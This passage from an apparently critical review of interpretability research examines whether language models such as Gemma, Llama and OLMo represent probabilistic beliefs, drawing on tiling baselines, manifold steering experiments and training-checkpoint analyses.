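Five real groups passed and no random groups did, which Levinson calls the central result. With only three random groups, this is not strong evidence. If all sixteen groups were equally likely to pass, five passes would miss all three random groups 29 per cent of the time. The p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, are calculated as if the 50 tokens were independent, but these tokens all come from the same group and the same stretches of text.

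The test also seems too easy to pass. Imagine three kinds of context that never mix, each with its own feature, and a token whose log-probability is −1, −3 and −6 in the three. The best single feature separates only one kind from the other two, which explains 84 per cent of the variance. The three weights identify all three kinds and explain all of the variance, so they pass the test even though this is pure tiling. A fairer baseline would be a regression on all the group's features at once. Predicting probabilities would also be better than predicting their logarithms, because under a real belief a token's probability is the weighted average of its probabilities at the corners.

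Levinson tested steering by pushing the model towards one corner of a group, letting it continue the text, and using another language model to judge whether the continuation matched a description of that corner. One random group scored 0.358, higher than every real candidate except 768_596. The paper defines the score in one place as the average over types and strengths of intervention, and in another as the score of the best combination. The results list a best type and strength for each group, which fits the second definition. Taking the best of nine combinations will raise every score somewhat by luck.

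Group 768_596 is the only group that both passed the prediction test and steered well, but it was also the only passing group that qualified for steering. The other four didn't qualify because their corners had no descriptions reliable enough to score. The steering test included eight real groups, so the one that had passed the prediction test would rank first by chance one time in eight.

Its details don't look much like a belief either. Levinson interprets the corners as third-person, first-person and second-person writing, but at each corner a single feature supplies at least 97 per cent of the group's activity, as expected under tiling. The evaluating model could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unsteered text. The weights predicted slightly worse than a constant guess in the interior, where a belief is a real mixture and the weights ought to matter most.

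Group 512_181 is a more interesting candidate for a belief. Its weights won for every token in both versions of the test, although nobody has convincingly explained what its corners mean. Levinson presents all of this as preliminary, which seems right. Gemma may well contain beliefs of this kind, but the method cannot yet tell them from groups of ordinary features. An untrained copy of the model would be a useful addition to the random groups, given the finding in the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). The method could also be tried on more layers and models, now that Google has released autoencoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes.

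### Straight lines and curves

A compromise between planting and searching is to put data from a known process in the prompt of a trained model. Dai and colleagues did this with HMM sequences, and could both decode and patch the model's belief. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler process, giving Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one roughly matched the true distribution.

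The model's activations for lists with different means lay along a smooth curve, and those for lists with different spreads lay along another. (Papers call such curves and surfaces manifolds.) When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the predicted mean followed quickly. The predicted spread first widened, as it should while the change was still unclear, and took about 300 tokens to settle.

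The curve is closer to state geometry than to belief geometry. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal observer knows the mean to within about 10, so each point on the curve stands for near-certainty about one value. This affects how to interpret the steering results. Sarfati and colleagues took the average activations for means of 300 and 700 and steered in a straight line from one towards the other. When the output's mean reached 500, its spread was far too large, whereas steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100. They conclude that straight-line steering pushes the model away from its natural activations.

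That may be so, but a linear belief representation would also give a wide output. In Mess3, the point halfway between two corners means that the two states are equally likely. An observer who considers means of 300 and 700 equally likely should predict a distribution with a standard deviation of about 224. The straight line may therefore be a reasonable way to produce uncertainty between two values, even though it is a bad way to produce a belief in the value between them.

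Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found the same contrast with days of the week. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers form a ring in calendar order. Steering around the ring from one day to another moved the model's answer through the days between. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between non-adjacent days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Again, a change of belief would also transfer probability directly from one day to another. This does not explain everything, since near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became likelier than any single day. On a measure of distance from the model's natural outputs, steering along the curve was on average 2.8 times better than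 steering in a straight line.

Both studies give causal evidence, because the edits changed the output in predictable ways. But Wurgaft and colleagues edited layer 28 of 32, and Sarfati and colleagues edited the last layer. At layers this late, as on Mess3, the edits may have changed a prediction rather than a belief.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this by steering the same model at layer 2. As they moved around the ring at a steady pace, the output hardly changed near each day, then changed rapidly on the way to the next. The smooth response appeared only when they steered at a later layer. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle, and that the points between them don't represent anything.

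They also tested uncertainty directly, with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activations stayed close to one day or the other and moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre of the ring, whereas a linear mixture of the two days should put an even split between them. The activations seem to encode a single day with lower confidence. This is evidence against a Mess3-like belief in that plane, but a belief over seven days needs six dimensions and the plane has only two, so the rest of the belief could lie elsewhere in the stream.

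### Beliefs about a story

*Stories in Space*, by Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), is the closest of these studies to ordinary reading. They stopped Llama 3.1 8B after each sentence of a short story and asked it to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. They also ran the model on the story without the question and fitted linear probes to predict the ratings from its activations. On new stories, the probes' typical error was 0.09, with ratings rescaled to 0 to 1.

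So the model has information about a story's mood before anyone asks for it. It is less clear whether this information is a belief. There is no ideal observer to compare it with, since the target is the model's own answer. That answer is also ambiguous, because a rating of 5 could mean either that the story is moderately happy or that the model can't tell.

Steering changed the ratings. Steering towards sadness also raised anger and lowered happiness, and the size of these side effects tended to depend on how close the emotions were in the model's ratings. As in Jerpelea's teacher, later layers undid an edit made at a single layer. Steering with the probes' directions worked only when Bigelow and colleagues applied it across seven layers, while steering with the difference between average activations worked at a single layer. The model may recompute the mood from the earlier text, as may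 have happened when Dai and colleagues patched early layers.

The evidence that models use the representations they form is stronger for a different kind of inference. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, isolates a subspace in the middle layers that forms as a model works out a task from examples. Removing the subspace made performance much worse, and restoring it after the researchers had corrupted the input brought performance back. These results show that the models depend on the subspace, but not that it holds probabilities.

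### Geometry across the training of a language model

All but one of these studies examined finished networks. The exception, *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Hong, Ma and Zhao, 2026), followed several concepts through the published checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open language model. The geometry of numbers, months and hours had reached half its final strength by 21 billion tokens of training. The ability to step through them, as in "three months after March", reached half its final level only after 84 billion or 630 billion tokens, depending on the concept. A researcher could therefore have found the geometry in the network long before the network could do the task.

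Hong and colleagues also tested whether the arrangement matters. Replacing a number's coordinates with those of another number ruined addition wherever the model could already add. They then fine-tuned an early checkpoint on addition. Adding a loss that pulled the numbers towards a regular helix let the model reach 90 per cent accuracy on unseen sums about five times sooner, but a helix with the numbers in shuffled positions did not help. The arrangement is useful for learning to add, although ordinary training may produce it for other reasons, such as which words occur near each other.

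This is also state geometry, because the prompt names the number or month and leaves nothing to be uncertain about. The delay between arrangement and ability may not hold for beliefs. None of these studies tracks a belief over the course of training on text.

Jerpelea's set-up would be the easiest place to do it. The student starts from random weights, and the exact belief is known at every token, so a researcher could refit the probe at each checkpoint and subtract its score at step zero. For an intervention test, the researcher could edit the student's belief at a middle layer and measure how far the student's output is from the correct next-token distribution. That distribution is the average of the teacher's eight distributions, weighted by the probability, under the edited belief, that the variable is in each state at the next token. The test could be run at the first checkpoint where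 the belief can be read and at every one after it.
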